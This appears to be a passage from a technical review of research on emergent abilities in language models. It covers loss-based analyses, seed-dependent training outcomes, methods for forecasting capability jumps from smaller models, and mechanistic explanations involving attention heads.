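In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same data. They plotted test scores against the loss on the training text (the pretraining loss) instead of model size. Models with the same loss scored about equally well, whatever their size.

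On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school maths problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then rose gradually rather than jumping.

Du and colleagues also tried two continuous measures on the exam questions. The probability of the right option showed the same bend. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for all the options, began to improve earlier. But it can improve without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts 70% on an arbitrary option and 10% on each of the others has an average score of 1.02. Giving every option 25% improves the score to 0.75. Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75 before the loss fell to 2.2.

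This also weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results. They reported that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, but some of the smooth improvement in that score could have come from less overconfident guessing. Their arithmetic results don't have this problem.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to models with the same training data and tokenizer, since both affect the loss. Du and colleagues didn't try continuous measures on the maths problems, where the exact-match argument is most relevant.

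In another reply, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) accept the arithmetic but question what follows from it. They note that the outcome people care about may itself be all-or-nothing, so a model can improve steadily and still become useful quite suddenly. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run, so a user gains little when a model goes from five wrong tokens to two.

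### Runs that either learn the task or fail

Studies of scale usually train one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small Transformers from 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that failed.

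Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful ones 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% across four model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 72%, although each run still scores either 0% or 90%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the second and third sizes. Someone who trained one model per size could see a jump at any point, or none. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models, where the most common score jumped while the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

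The two groups remained when each answer was scored by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and single-layer models failed however wide they were. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

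Training large models 80 times takes too much compute, so for language models the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output weights of Qwen2.5 models and continued training on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the 0.5-billion-weight model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, which is the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or higher. A score near 0% means that a model isn't answering in the multiple-choice format, so the split is mostly between runs that relearned the format and runs that didn't. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether knowledge or reasoning also depends on the seed.

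Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten Pythia models trained from scratch at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million or more weights learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The training step at which models learned it varied from run to run, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

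The researchers then patched the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing probability for the right answer. Two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns, much like those in an induction circuit. The researchers had picked the 16 heads because patching them helped, but the result still shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the computation. They argue that larger models succeed more often because they learn such patterns sooner and more reliably.

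That doesn't necessarily conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size has no detectable effect on when induction heads begin to form. The Pythia experiment included smaller models, and it measured when an ability was fully developed rather than when the first signs of a head appeared. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads made learning more efficient, as theories of simplified attention predict.

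### Forecasting from smaller models

Forecasts are easier once models have started to improve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. But its fit excludes runs less than 5 points above chance, so the method can't forecast when an ability will first appear. It may also fail on some tasks, since *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that accuracy follows no predictable law more often than not.

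To forecast a jump, researchers need some signal from models that still appear to fail, such as a very low success rate. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a method called PassUntil measures these rates finely enough to predict a larger model's chance of solving a given problem.

Snell and colleagues get a signal from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. It makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. Their forecast has three steps:

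1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples, D, and find the pretraining loss E at which each set starts to beat chance.
2. Fit the curve E = k (log D)^α + C.
3. Set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The curve then gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true loss on all four tests. They could forecast about four times ahead in training compute on exam questions and school maths, but only about twice ahead on the other two tests.

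An error of 0.1 nats can matter a lot for large models. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They estimated that reaching this point would take about 325 billion weights, up from 70 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the weights alone and make the test easier. For instance, they show the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. Accuracy rises smoothly as they reveal more, even in models that score near zero without help. In its simplest form, their law is

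accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, revealing half the solution helps as much as about 30 times more compute. The researchers fit the law to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to forecast how a large model will do alone.

A forecast based on models trained with at most 10^20 operations came within 3 points of the 25.9% that a model trained with 10^23 operations scored on school maths problems. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Both forecasts spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, far beyond the fourfold range of the fine-tuning method. Across several model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

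The most accurate forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token. Like the equation for induction heads, all these methods work only for abilities that researchers already know to look for, and most hints need worked solutions. The main results leave out cases where every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict a jump that never happens. There was only one run at the largest size. If success there depends on the seed, a good forecast should give the chance of success as well as a score.

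### What a jump in scores reveals about mechanisms

The shape of a curve of scores against model size doesn't show whether larger models compute the answer differently. Scores can rise sharply even if every model uses the same mechanism and larger ones just carry it out more reliably. A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes, as in the quantisation model, where many separate jumps average out.

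Interventions such as activation patching can test this more directly. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao also recommends comparing prompts with and without worked examples. If a jump appears only when the prompt includes examples, larger models may have become better at recognizing the task rather than doing it.

Comparing models of different sizes can still help researchers decide where to look. For example, single-layer models fail at any width, which suggests that the addition task needs steps in successive layers, as an ordinary induction circuit does. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same size may be even more useful, because these runs share an architecture and differ mainly in their random seeds.

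Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability the model already has. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether a fine-tuned small model relies on the same kinds of heads as a larger model that needs no fine-tuning.
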